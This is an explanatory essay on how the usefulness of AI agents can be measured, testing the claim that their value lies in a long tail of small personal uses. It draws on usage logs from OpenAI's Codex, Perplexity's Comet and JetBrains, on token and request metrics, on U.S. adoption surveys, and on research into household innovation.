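# Measuring how useful AI agents are when their value is spread over many small, personal uses

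## What the long-tail claim says about AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes several actions with software tools to complete a user's task, such as booking a train, clearing out a mailbox or repairing a program. Companies have sold agents to the general public since about 2025, and economists, journalists and the companies themselves have been trying to work out how useful the agents are.

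The long-tail claim is that most of the value of AI agents comes from uses that are small, personal and different for each user. A use is one kind of task that a person gives an agent, such as sorting a school choir's invoices. The claim is one hypothesis about why the usefulness of agents is hard to measure. If it is right, lists of popular uses, surveys and showcase demonstrations can give a misleading picture of how useful agents are. Some of the evidence suggests that the claim may be wrong.

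### From answering to acting

Bhatia (2026) explains in *I've been using an AI agent for a month* that a chatbot drafts an email, while an agent also finds the relevant information and sends the email. Both run on a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text how to answer in words, but the agent can also use tools such as a browser or a calendar.

In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025), most of them employees of the search company Perplexity, studied users of Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent that Perplexity launched in July 2025. They describe a loop in which the agent plans a step, carries it out with a tool, checks the result and plans again. One sample request is to unsubscribe from all promotional email that arrives more than twice a month. The agent has to search the mailbox, count messages by sender, follow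 the unsubscribe links, and change its plan when a link leads to a login page. In *How I'm Using AI Agents*, Caplan (2026) reports that in a single week agents booked Amtrak tickets, found an important contract that Caplan had overlooked, and turned a bookshelf into a visual reading list.

The line between chatbot and agent is blurry. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, a study by OpenAI staff and academics working with them, treat ChatGPT as the chatbot and Codex, which OpenAI first designed for software development, as the agent. Yet in one week of June 2026, 21.9% of the turns in ChatGPT conversations used an outside tool, and only 60.3% of Codex turns did. Definitions also vary. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines an agent as a model that repeatedly plans, reasons and uses tools, which would include a system that only searches and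 reads. Yang and colleagues are stricter and count a request only if the agent took control of the browser or acted in another application, because a web search changes nothing in the world. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* uses "agentic AI" only for groups of coordinated agents. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, complain of "growing imprecision" about the subject. Two careful counts of agent users can therefore differ widely just because they define agents differently.

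### Head and tail in online bookselling

The claim's terms, "head" and "tail", come from the economics of product variety. A physical bookshop has limited shelf space and fills it mostly with titles that many customers want, which are the head of the market. An online shop can also list the tail, the many titles that have few buyers each.

Brynjolfsson, Smith and Hu (2003), in *Consumer Surplus in the Digital Economy*, estimated that Amazon's wider selection of books raised consumer surplus, meaning what books were worth to readers beyond what they paid, by $731 million to $1.03 billion in 2000. That was at least five times the gain from stronger competition and lower prices in the same market. Amazon offered over 23 times as many titles as a typical Barnes & Noble superstore had on its shelves, and 57 times as many as a large independent shop. The gain from variety came from a very large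 number of books that hardly anyone bought. In *A Longer Tail?*, Brynjolfsson, Hu and Smith credit Chris Anderson of *Wired* with coining the term "the Long Tail" in 2004.

The size of such a tail depends on a curve. Amazon shows a book's sales rank but not its sales, so the economists used a power law to get from one to the other:

sales = a × rank^(−b)

This relationship is a straight line on logarithmic scales. If b were 1, the 100,000th title would sell a tenth as many copies as the 10,000th. The same economists later studied a much larger sample from 2008 and found that the line bends, with sales falling faster and faster towards the obscure end. The tail therefore had fewer sales than the old model implied, a difference that The Scholarly Kitchen's *Statistical meaning of The Long Tail* (2010) called "startling". Estimating the unseen uses of agents by extending a curve past the visible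 ones risks the same overestimate.

For agents, the head is the few uses that many people share, and the tail is the many uses that each have few users. An idiosyncratic use is one that a single person values and few others share. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) describes what is probably an example. Danny John Kurian, an IT consultant in Bengaluru, is building an agent because he kept throwing out groceries he had forgotten about. Whether this use belongs in the tail depends on how broadly it is defined. Wasted food is a common problem, and a researcher who classified the project as "household management" would place it in the head.

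Agents might do for small tasks what Amazon did for obscure books, which most bookshops didn't have the shelf space to stock. Ordinary software has a similar limit, since nobody will develop and market an app for one choir's invoices. Every's *The magic minimum for AI agents* adds that people remember only the tools they use a lot, which is why Google's co-founder Larry Page favoured products that people would use as often as a toothbrush. The essay argues that an agent can be worth having even if it isn't used daily, so agents make the long tail of small uses practical to serve. This argument is a reason to look for valuable uses in the tail, but it isn't evidence that they exist.

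The comparison with books also fails in ways that matter for measurement, most seriously because agents have no catalogue. *Choice trumps price on the Internet* quotes the economists' description of online retail as "a specialty store and a personalized shopping assistant" for every shopper, and a reader in such a store can come across a book without having heard of it. But an agent's user, as *Looking for AI use-cases* pointed out in 2024, has to notice a task that takes up a lot of time and then realise that a tool could do it. For that reason alone, most of a long tail of possible uses may go untried.

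Under a flat subscription, individual agent uses also have no prices. A book sale is evidence that the buyer thought the book was worth its price, but one more request to an agent is evidence only that the user thought it was worth typing. Unlike a book, which is ready to read when it arrives, a new agent use takes time and effort to set up before it works for the first time, and it may never work.

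### Three claims in one

The long-tail claim is that people use AI agents for different things, that much of the agents' value comes from these differing uses, and that common measures miss them. Any of these three statements can be true while another is false.

The evidence that uses differ is mixed. Yang and colleagues sorted Comet requests into 90 tasks, and the top ten made up 55% of requests. The most common, help with course exercises, made up only 9%. Requests also differed by occupation. Learning and research accounted for 43% of students' requests and 12% of those from people in marketing and sales. By contrast, *How are AI agents used?* (2026) found that 67% of the 177,000 tools developers have published for agents are for software development and IT. But the number of tools is a poor guide to use. Finance and business management had 18% of the tools and 5% of the downloads. Counting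 tools also wouldn't reveal specific uses of general tools, such as an agent sorting a choir's invoices through ordinary email and spreadsheet tools.

The evidence for the claim about value is mostly testimony. In *Making the unnecessary easier*, a blogger who has automated a good deal of work writes that "Productivity is deeply personal" and that the most useful scripts are of no interest to anyone else. But those scripts were written by hand, and the blogger was still looking for things to do with AI. A wide variety of uses doesn't settle the question either, because each use could be worth very little.

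Whether common measures miss the tail depends on the measure. Google's ATLAS findings on the use of its AI tools, reprinted by Human Progress, place over 86% of interactions outside work and suggest that standard economic metrics may miss the value at home. That may well be right about economic statistics, but it is little evidence about a tail, because a household use can be extremely popular and rank at the top of every usage log without being counted in national accounts.

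### An example with ten users

Suppose ten people each save 120 minutes a week with an agent. Each person saves 20 minutes on one use that all ten have in common, and 20 minutes on each of five uses that nobody else shares.

| | Users | Minutes saved per week, all users | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shared use | 10 | 200 | 17% |
| Any one private use | 1 | 20 | 1.7% |
| All fifty private uses | 10 | 1,000 | 83% |

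The shared use is the largest single use, ten times as large as the next. But a survey that lists only the shared use misses 83% of the time saved. The rest is spread over private uses, none of which would look worth adding to the questionnaire on its own.

All three statements are true with these numbers, but changing one assumption can make at least one of them false. If each private use saves one minute instead of twenty, people's uses differ as much as before, but the survey misses only 20% of the total. If the survey asks how many minutes the agent saved altogether, and people can answer accurately, it misses none of the total, although it wouldn't show which uses saved the time.

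TidBITS's *Why AI Agents Fill Me with Dread* argues that training and maintaining an AI assistant would be far more work than doing the tasks yourself, partly because so many of them require personal knowledge. Suppose each of a person's five private uses saves 20 minutes a week but takes 15 minutes to explain and check, while the one shared use saves 20 minutes and needs no supervision. The private uses then save a net 25 minutes per person, and the tail's share of the time saved drops from 83% to 56%. If each private use needed more than 20 minutes of supervision, it would take more time than it saved. This objection applies most to the tail, because thousands of people can share the instructions for a popular use, but each person has to write the instructions for a private one.

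### Adoption, use, usefulness and value

Adoption means that a person has started using an agent. Yang and colleagues count anyone who made at least one request that the agent acted on. Some figures are looser. For example, the OECD cites a survey on the programmers' site Stack Overflow in which nearly half of respondents use agents or plan to, and it warns against confusing adoption with maturity.

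Use is how much people do with an agent once they have it. Economists call adoption the extensive margin and use the intensive margin, and for agents the two can differ widely. Among active OpenAI users with personal accounts, Johnston and colleagues found that fewer than 1% had used Codex in the previous 28 days, but that Codex produced 16.5% of the combined output of Codex and ChatGPT, measured in tokens (the small units in which models write text).

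An agent's usefulness is how much better off a person is than they would have been without it, after subtracting the time spent explaining the task and checking and fixing the agent's work. An agent that scans the news every half hour for someone who doesn't need to follow it is used often but isn't useful. Economic value is usefulness measured in money, whether or not anyone pays. The ten people in the example each save 120 minutes, but an hour may be worth much more to one of them than to another, so the value of their savings can differ greatly.

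### The rival explanation

Perhaps agents are of little use to most people. We would expect scattered anecdotes and no common use from a product whose enthusiasts keep looking for something to do with it.

People who know the technology well take this view seriously. In *On the usefulness of AI agents*, an academic who had researched agents for two years wrote in 2026 that they had no urge to ask one for anything after work. The essay gives several possible reasons, including a comfortable life with little bureaucracy to deal with and a deliberate habit of doing few things on a computer. It also cautions that popularity shows demand without showing value. The blogger in *Making the unnecessary easier* watched videos of agents ordering a sandwich and managing dozens of messaging services, and thought that most of it didn't need doing. Forward Future's *Why don't people care about AI agents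 yet?* makes a perhaps stronger point, that email, calendars and spreadsheets often meet ordinary needs already. TechRadar's *Uber, DoorDash, and Airbnb say AI agents aren't taking off* reports that all three companies have said so.

The news from those three companies fits both accounts. Rides and takeaway meals are typical showcase tasks, and a person whose agent is valuable for unusual personal tasks may never use it to order dinner. But a useless product would also lack popular uses, so their absence isn't evidence of a hidden long tail of uses.

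A third possibility is that agents are extremely useful for programming and of minor use everywhere else. Programming is a common use of agents, and Johnston and colleagues found that software work made up the largest share of Codex tasks in every group they studied.

Following the same people for months would help to tell these accounts apart. If private uses are worth having, people should repeat them after the novelty has gone, or keep bringing new ones, since some valuable jobs, such as disputing a bill, come up only once. If agents are of little use, requests should fall off after the first weeks. The evidence so far counts against agents being of little use, at least for some users. Weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and the share of individual users who delegated at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold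 over the first half of the year. On Comet, requests shifted over time from travel and media towards productivity, learning and careers, which does not look like idle experimenting. However, both studies come from companies that sell the product, and the Codex result may reflect programming more than any long tail of uses.

A sharper test would take the agent away from a random half of its users for a month. If the agent is of little use, few of them will notice. If its value is spread over a long tail of small uses, they will want it back and will name different tasks as the reason. If most of them name the same task, the value lies mainly in that task.

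## Choosing what to count: users, requests, tokens or tasks

A trial that took the agent away from half its users would measure usefulness fairly directly, but most of the evidence comes from usage logs, or telemetry, the provider's records of what users ask its system to do and what the system does. Researchers can use these logs to count an agent's users, the days they used it, the requests they made, or the tokens the model read and wrote. With more work, they can estimate how many tasks the agent completed and how many hours the same work would have taken a person. Two of these measures can support opposite conclusions about how useful the same product was in the same month.

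### Users and tokens in the Codex study

In OpenAI's study of its agent Codex, Johnston and colleagues counted both users and tokens. They looked at everyone who had used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to June 11, 2026. The extensive margin was the share of these people who had used Codex at all, and the intensive margin was Codex's share of the output tokens, the text that the models generated.

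| Type of account | Share of active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | almost all | 99.8% |

Only a minority of users in organisations use Codex, but it already accounts for more tokens there than ChatGPT, because the average Codex user produced about 10 times as many tokens with Codex as the average active user produced with ChatGPT. For personal accounts, the multiple is at least 20.

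The token share mixes the two margins, because it rises both when more people start using Codex and when existing users do more with it. Tokens per Codex user would isolate the intensive margin.

A count of users is the right measure of how far agents have spread. It gives a person with one small use the same weight as a programmer who runs agents all day, so it doesn't show how much each person does with them. It can also be hard to get right. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) examined a company whose logs indicated that 113 of its developers had used neither of two AI coding tools, but 36 of them had submitted at least one code change that the company had labelled as created by AI.

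### The average user and the total

Among engineers in organisations, Codex made up 26.8% of the average user's tokens but 88.3% of the group's total. Either figure could be reported as Codex's share of these engineers' AI use, but the first weights every person equally, while the second gives more weight to people who use more tokens.

Suppose nine of a company's ten engineers each produce 1 unit of text without the agent, and the tenth produces 60 units, all with the agent. The agent's share is 0% for nine engineers and 100% for one, so the average share per engineer is 10%. But the agent produced 60 of the company's 69 units, so its share of all the text is 87%. If the tenth engineer had also produced 1 unit, both figures would have been 10%.

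In symbols, let t be the number of tokens that a person produces and s the share of them that comes from the agent:

average share = sum of s ÷ number of people

total share = sum of (t × s) ÷ sum of t

The total share is higher than the average individual share when the people who produce the most text also rely most on the agent. The difference equals the covariance of t and s divided by the average t, which in the example is 5.31 ÷ 6.9, or 77 percentage points.

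The gap is proportionally wider for legal staff, for whom Codex made up 1.9% of the average user's tokens but 17.6% of the group's total. The first figure is better for judging whether lawyers have changed how they work, because it describes a typical lawyer. The second is more useful to whoever pays for the computing.

How uses rank also depends on what is counted. Johnston and colleagues mostly rank kinds of task by their share of the average user's requests, but they also report how many users tried each kind at least once, and some of their charts count tokens. A use that everyone tries once a month would rank near the top by number of users and near the bottom by tokens. A few heavy users can determine the ranking by tokens. At OpenAI, the median employee's agents ran for 2.5 hours on June 11, while those of employees at the 99th percentile ran for about 71 hours a day, which is possible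 because one person can run several agents at once.

Measures that give each person equal weight are safer for testing the long-tail claim because they keep a few very heavy users from obscuring everyone else's use. They don't measure what a use is worth.

### What makes a use agentic

All of these figures depend on what counts as using an agent. Johnston and colleagues mostly classify use by product, but if every turn (one request and its response) that calls a tool counted as agentic, most agentic use could be in ChatGPT. Tool calls occur in 60.3% of Codex turns and 21.9% of ChatGPT turns, so ChatGPT accounts for most tool-calling turns if it handles more than 2.75 turns for every Codex turn. It probably does on personal accounts, where it produces five times as many tokens as Codex and its turns are likely to be shorter.

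A ChatGPT turn that looks up train times counts as agentic if any tool call qualifies, but not under the stricter rule that Yang and colleagues apply to Comet, which requires the agent to control the browser or act in another application. That rule also excludes tools that only run code. Read literally, it might exclude a Codex turn in which the agent wrote and tested a program on the user's own computer, which most people would consider a typical job for an agent.

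The choice of what to count also affects measured growth. *How are AI agents used?* sorts agents' tools into those that read data, those that analyse it and those that act on something, for example by sending an email. Action tools rose from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Counting only action tools would therefore give a growth factor 2.4 times as large as counting all tools. However, the study measures use by downloads, and someone who downloads a tool once may call it a thousand times or never.

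Comet's rule makes sense for a study of what people let agents do on their behalf. It works less well for measuring usefulness, because a person who asks an agent to compare five boilers may get everything they wanted from a search.

### Requests and active days

Counting requests shows how much people use an agent after they first try it. Yang and colleagues grouped Comet's users by the date they first had access to the browser, and calculated two ratios for each group. The adoption ratio is the group's share of all agent users divided by its share of all Comet users, and the usage ratio is its share of agent requests divided by the same figure. A ratio above 1 means the group is overrepresented.

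| Access from | Share of Comet users | Share of agent users | Share of agent requests | Adoption ratio | Usage ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 9, 2025 | 4.3% | 7.7% | 18.9% | 1.79 | 4.40 |
| August 13, 2025 | 28.3% | 38.1% | 48.5% | 1.35 | 1.71 |
| October 2, 2025 | 67.4% | 54.2% | 32.7% | 0.80 | 0.49 |

Most of the people who used the agent were in the October group, but that group made only a third of the requests. Members of the July group were about twice as likely to try the agent as members of the October group, and on average each made nine times as many requests.

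Much of that ninefold difference is probably due to how long each group had access. The data end on October 22, so the July group had up to 106 days and the October group had 21. Per day of access, the July group made only about 1.8 times as many requests as the October group, and the August group made about the same number. This correction is rough, because some people in the earlier groups must have started late, which would make their true daily rate higher, and newcomers may experiment more in their first weeks. The groups also differ in what they were willing to pay, because at first Perplexity offered Comet only to subscribers on its $200-a-month plan and some people from a waiting list.

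Counting requests instead of users also changes which occupations rank highest. Hospitality workers, a small group in the sample, had the highest adoption ratio (1.36) but ranked fifth by usage, while marketing and sales workers ranked first by usage (1.46). Finance workers were slightly overrepresented among agent users (1.01) but underrepresented in requests (0.86). Students had average adoption (1.00) but were overrepresented in requests (1.26).

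Counting requests can mislead because they vary enormously in size. In its June 2026 report on the use of its Claude models, Anthropic found that the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 exchanges, while the median session that did so in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, contained a single human prompt. A person who switches from chat to Claude Code makes far fewer requests for the same article. Johnston and colleagues expect counts of users, chats and messages to become less informative as agents spread, partly for this reason.

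Some requests don't come from a person. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), which proposes measuring adoption by how people use the systems their employer has deployed, acknowledges that its counts assume a human starts each interaction. An agent told to look for concert tickets every hour would run 720 times a month, even if its owner no longer wanted tickets.

Active days avoid some of these problems, because a day counts once however many requests a person makes. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar measure after describing a public argument about AI adoption at Google. The programmer Steve Yegge had called it shallow. Google replied that 40,000 people there used agents every week, and Yegge proposed a threshold of four million tokens a day. Agarwal and colleagues point out that both could be right, since a few people use most of the tokens.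 They suggest also reporting how many engineers use agents on most working days.

Counting the people who use an agent on most days is a sensible way to measure whether agents have become a habit at work, but it would miss many private uses. A treasurer who uses an agent once every four weeks for a choir's invoices would not be counted. The same treasurer would appear in every 28-day count of users, but in only one weekly count out of four.

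### Why tokens measure cost

Providers charge many of their customers by the token, so tokens are a natural measure of what an agent costs to run. They also reflect how much text the model processed, but neither cost nor the amount of text is the same as benefit to the user.

The same job can take very different numbers of tokens. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave 500 real software problems to agents running on eight different models, with four attempts at each problem. The most expensive attempt typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and in extreme cases 30 times as many. Accuracy rose slightly from the cheapest attempt to the next, then levelled off. In the expensive attempts, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files.

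Even the choice of programming language affects token counts. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) found that agents wrote 1.28 to 1.69 times as many tokens to solve a problem in OCaml as in Python.

Studies also differ in which tokens they count. Johnston and colleagues count only the tokens that models generate. Agarwal and colleagues, who studied engineers at the software company JetBrains, also count the tokens sent to the models. The median call in their study sent about 400 times as many tokens as it returned. Most of the tokens sent were earlier material that the agent resent at every step.

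The JetBrains study is the most direct comparison of tokens with output. It tracked the token use and commits (changes saved to the company's code) of 404 engineers for five weeks. In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, they made only about 10% more commits. Among weeks with similar numbers of commits, token use at the 90th percentile was 39 to 240 times that at the 10th.

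The extra tokens may still have been useful. In a separate survey at the company, technical staff had used their coding agent for something other than coding in 89% of the cases they described, including research and planning, and most of that work doesn't have to produce a commit. The study is good evidence that token counts are a poor guide to how much code people produce, but it doesn't show what else the tokens helped them do.

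Counting tokens can also change how people behave. *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes reports that Amazon employees ran agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard, which the company shut down in May 2026. In an October memo, Amazon called token counts a "deeply flawed" way to judge productivity, but also said that measures of AI use "correlate well with the outputs that matter". Both statements can be true, because a measure can correlate with output across a large company and still be useless for judging one person or one use.

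Anthropic's June report has the best evidence that tokens track value. The company matched each work conversation to the occupation that usually does that kind of task, and compared the tokens used with the occupation's median wage. Better-paid work generally took more tokens. Conversations in the best-paid third of occupations used 2.07 times as many as those in the worst-paid third. For example, marketing managers earn about twice as much as editors ($80 an hour against $37), and conversations about marketing managers' tasks used about 2.5 times as many tokens as those about editors' tasks.

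The exceptions are large, though. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants ($68 an hour against $24), yet conversations about pharmacists' tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist might need only one sentence about whether two drugs are safe together, but that sentence could be very valuable.

About 44% of the link between wages and tokens comes from differences in what people were making. Conversations about building an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, while those producing an explanation used about a fifth as many. Conversations in the best-paid third also had 1.53 times as many turns, which could reflect close collaboration or repeated corrections. A wage measures what an hour of someone's labour costs, regardless of whether the agent's work was good.

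The comparison also leaves out personal conversations, so it doesn't support valuing personal uses by their tokens. Doing so would bias the evidence against the long-tail claim. Building an app takes far more tokens than chasing a late payment from a choir member, so software would dominate the ranking whatever the uses were worth.

### Completed tasks and hours of human work

People use agents to get things done, so completed tasks seem like a better unit, but it isn't obvious where one task ends and the next begins. Yang and colleagues treat a request to unsubscribe from frequent promotional emails as two tasks: finding the emails and unsubscribing. Someone else might count it as one task, or as one task per mailing list.

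It is also hard to tell whether the agent succeeded. Software problems like those Bai and colleagues used come with tests that the agent's solution has to pass, but hardly any personal uses do. For its January report, Anthropic (2026) had Claude read each anonymised transcript and judge how successful the work had been. This is practical for a very large number of conversations, but a transcript usually ends before the user would discover a mistake, such as a train ticket booked for the wrong day. Counting finished outputs is easier but less informative. Anthropic's June report found an output in 93% of conversations, but it counted any explanation as an output.

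Hours of human work put different tasks on a common scale. Johnston and colleagues used a small language model to estimate how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would have needed, without AI, for the work in a sample of Codex conversations. They checked the method on 1,000 problems from Codeforces, a site for competitive programmers. The estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers and at 0.69 with the site's difficulty scores.

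So the method can tell a short programming problem from a long one. But a correlation doesn't test whether the estimates are the right size, because doubling every estimate would give the same score, and the total number of hours depends on their size. Programming puzzles are also a weak check on estimates for household paperwork, where the time needed depends on what the person already knows and where they keep their files.

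A bigger problem is that the estimate measures the length of the task, which may be very different from the time the agent saved. An experienced bookkeeper might need one hour for invoices that take a choir's treasurer three. The estimate also doesn't account for the time the user spends checking the result, or for whether the agent finished the job.

Many people give agents work that they would never have done themselves. In the JetBrains survey, respondents reported work of this kind in 58% of the answers about coding agents. One engineer described a problem that would have taken weeks, "so we would never have picked it up". The agent didn't save those weeks, because nobody would have spent them on the problem. If a person would have skipped a six-hour job because it wasn't worth six hours, six hours is an upper limit on what the result was worth to them.

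Hours of human work are the best of these units for comparing the size of what people delegate. To measure usefulness, a researcher also needs to know what the person would have done without the agent, and the logs don't record that. This information matters a good deal for the long tail, which may consist largely of small jobs that nobody got round to before.

The JetBrains survey asked people how much time they had saved. The median was 3 hours a week for those who used their agent only for coding, and 10 hours for those who also used it for at least two other kinds of work. We would expect this difference if much of the value came from a variety of uses. However, heavier users will tend both to save more time and to find more uses for their agent, and respondents' estimates of the time saved may be wrong.

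## Asking people what they use agents for

Usage logs don't record what people would have done without an agent, or what they do with other companies' products, so researchers have to ask people. Most large American surveys are about AI in general, not agents, but they provide the best evidence of how much a survey's design can change its results.

Researchers have to decide whom to ask, how to define the technology, how far back to ask about, whether to offer a list of uses, and how to ask how much people use the technology and how much it helps them. Any of these choices can make a survey miss small personal uses.

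### Whom to ask

*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from late 2025 that gave adoption rates of 18%, 41% and 78%.

| Survey | Who answers | What the rate describes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey (Census Bureau) | Businesses of all sizes | Firms that use AI | 18% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI, which produces text, images or code, for their job | 41% |
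| Survey of Business Uncertainty (Atlanta Fed) | Senior executives | Workers whose employer uses AI | 78% |

Suppose an economy has ten firms. Nine have two employees each and don't use AI. The tenth has 82 employees, and 40 of them use it. This economy has three correct adoption rates: 10% of firms use AI, 40% of workers use it, and 82% of workers have an employer that uses it.

The American economy follows a similar pattern. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of firms but provide only 27% of jobs, and the largest firms are the most likely to use AI.

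Firm size explains only part of the difference, though. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) analysed extra questions that the Census Bureau added to its business survey from November 2025 to February 2026. They found that weighting firms by their number of employees raises the adoption rate from 18% to 32%, still far below 78%. Their co-author John Haltiwanger says in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026) that rates reach 50% to 70% among larger firms in the industries that use AI most. The surveys of executives sample many such firms, so their figures are similarly high.

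The executives' figure also covers more kinds of technology. According to Goldschlag in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, they answered questions about technologies ranging from language models to robots and self-driving vehicles. For language models alone, the executives' rate was 54%, not far above the 41% of workers who said they used generative AI.

The best way to learn how useful agents are to people is to ask individuals. The Real-Time Population Survey is the only one of the three that covers life outside work, and it found that about half of the population used generative AI there. A survey of firms leaves out personal uses, such as a volunteer using an agent to handle a choir's invoices. It can also miss small uses at work, because the person answering for the firm may not know about them. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of firms used AI in a business function, but that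 workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms. Even the higher figure includes only firms where the respondent knew that workers were using AI.

A household survey can cover personal uses, but a household is too large a unit for counting them. In a Census Bureau survey from June 2025, summarised in USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026), 57% of adults said that someone in their household had used AI in the past two months. A household where five people use AI for five different things counts the same as one where a teenager tried a chatbot once, and the parent who answers may not know what the teenager used it for.

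### What counts as using AI

From September 2023 to October 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms whether they had used AI "in producing goods or services". The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that this wording left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. In November 2025 the bureau began asking about AI "in any of its business functions", and the adoption rate rose almost at once from about 10% to 17%.

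The new wording made more difference in some industries than in others. A manufacturer that used AI to write advertisements, but not to make anything, could now answer yes. Allen's figures imply that firms in professional services were nearly five times as likely as manufacturers to report using AI under the old wording, but less than three times as likely under the new one.

The old wording had also reversed a comparison between the United States and Europe. More workers used AI in the United States, but more firms appeared to use it in Europe. The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) attributes this contradiction to differences in the survey questions. European statisticians list eight AI technologies and ask whether the firm uses any of them for any purpose. The share of European firms that use AI for any purpose is on average five times the share that use it for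 production. Counting only use in production, American firms were ahead in early 2025, at 7% against an EU average of about 4%.

If the same ratio held in the United States, about 34% of American firms would have been using AI for some purpose. But the new American question found only 17%. That is below the EU's figure of about 20% (five times 4%), so the new question doesn't put American firms ahead either. The claim that they lead depends on the narrow question about production and on an extrapolation from it.

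The economists at the St. Louis Fed suggest that part of the remaining gap exists because a list of eight named technologies covers uses that a single general question misses. If they are right, a general question about agents would also miss many small uses.

How a survey defines AI matters as much as the purposes it asks about. Goldschlag reproduces the definition in the Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey, which describes AI as a branch of computer science and engineering "devoted to making machines intelligent". A choir treasurer whose email program sorts invoices may not realise that this definition covers the program. More recent questionnaires name products such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, which people recognise more easily, but respondents may then leave out an agent that came with their browser or their bank's app.

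None of the definitions that Goldschlag collects separates agents from chatbots. A survey could instead ask what software did for the respondent in the past week, for example whether a program sent a message, filled in a form or changed a file. Respondents wouldn't need to know what an agent is. The question would exclude searches, as Yang and colleagues do in their count of Comet requests.

### How far back to ask

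The Census Bureau's standard question for firms covers two weeks, and its question for households covers two months. A short period misses people who use agents rarely. Two weeks would catch only about one in 26 people who use an agent once a year.

Asking about a short period can still give the right total number of uses, but it can miss many of the people who use agents. If 26 people each use an agent once a year, at different times, one of them will report it in a typical fortnight. Multiplying by 26 gives the right number of uses for the year, but counting only the people who reported a use would miss the other 25.

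This correction also requires a survey that runs all year, because many uses are seasonal. Anthropic found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal conversations also rose from around 35% of the total on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, so researchers who ask about "yesterday" will undercount personal uses if they skip Sundays and Mondays.

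Asking about a longer period catches more of the rare uses, but people forget more of them. *The frequency of end-user innovation* (Franke, Schirg and Reinsberger, 2016) cites a 1965 study in which 97% of people remembered a hospital stay ten weeks later, but only 68% remembered it after a year. Far fewer would probably remember something as minor as an agent chasing a refund for them a year ago.

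### Lists and open questions

Many surveys ask people to choose from a list of uses. In the Census Bureau's household survey, 35.1% of adults reported that someone used AI to search for information, 22.9% to brainstorm, 20.9% to help with work and 11.7% to help with school. Only 4.5% reported using AI instead of hiring a person, which might be a sign of a more valuable use.

The business survey had a longer list of tasks that workers might use generative AI for. Bonney and colleagues found that, among firms whose workers used it, 85% reported using it for writing or editing, 50% for searching for information or technical help, and 47% for analysing documents. About 65% reported at most three kinds of task.

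That last figure is weak evidence that people have few uses for AI, because the list had only ten entries and one of them, "writing or editing", covers tasks as different as a grant application and a letter of condolence. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* reports that workers in the occupations with the most AI use apply it to different parts of their jobs.

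Lists of uses are quick to fill in, give answers that are easy to compare, and remind people of uses they would otherwise forget. But the choir's treasurer would have to tick a box such as "Information processing, paperwork, or filing", which doesn't show what the specific use was. If nothing on the list seems to fit, the treasurer may tick nothing. Lists often include a box for "other", but it takes more effort to fill in, and researchers then have to read what people wrote.

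An open question lets people describe their uses in detail, but they will tend to name the first one or two they think of, which are likely to be recent, frequent or impressive. A person with thirty small uses may mention only two.

### Learning from surveys of household innovation

Economists have had a similar problem measuring things that people invent for themselves, such as a modified tool or a home-made program. Official surveys of innovation covered only firms, so von Hippel, de Jong and Flowers surveyed 1,173 UK adults by telephone for *Comparing Business and Household Sector Innovation in Consumer Products* (2010).

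Interviewers asked separately about software and physical products, and about creating something new and modifying something existing. The questions covered the past three years. Anyone who said yes then described in their own words what they had done.

The survey's estimate would have been several times too high if the researchers had not checked the answers. At first 365 people, or 31%, reported an innovation. The researchers removed 199 of them who knew of an equivalent product they could have bought, or who had done the work as part of their job. They removed another 62 after reading descriptions of the innovations, such as installing a software update. This left 104 people, or 8.9% of the sample, and 6.1% after weighting the results to match the population.

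Even 6.1% of British adults is nearly 2.9 million people. The researchers estimate that consumers spent over 1.4 times as much developing products as all British firms spent on R&D for consumer products. Only 17% of the innovations spread to anyone else. Many small projects, most used only by their makers, therefore added up to a large total that was missing from official statistics. The long-tail claim predicts a similar result for agents.

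Many people forgot their innovations even when an interviewer prompted them. Franke and colleagues used the same telephone script in Vienna and identified 10.8% of 166 people as innovators. They then interviewed 34 of the people who had said no, mostly at home, and showed them posters picturing other people's innovations. Eleven of the 34 remembered an innovation that met the same definition.

Applying that rate to everyone who hadn't qualified on the telephone raises the total to 39.7%. With only 34 interviews, the total could be anywhere from roughly 28% to 55% due to sampling error alone, but even the low end is more than twice the telephone figure. The posters don't seem to have encouraged careless claims. Researchers rejected 8 of the 19 innovations people reported in the second interview, about the same proportion as the 14 of 32 they rejected after the telephone calls.

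People had spent an average of €71 on the innovations they forgot, compared with €231 on those they mentioned by telephone. If these averages hold for the whole sample, the telephone interviews missed 73% of the innovators but only 45% of the money they had spent on their latest innovations. A survey of agent users could similarly miss most uses and a smaller but still large share of their value.

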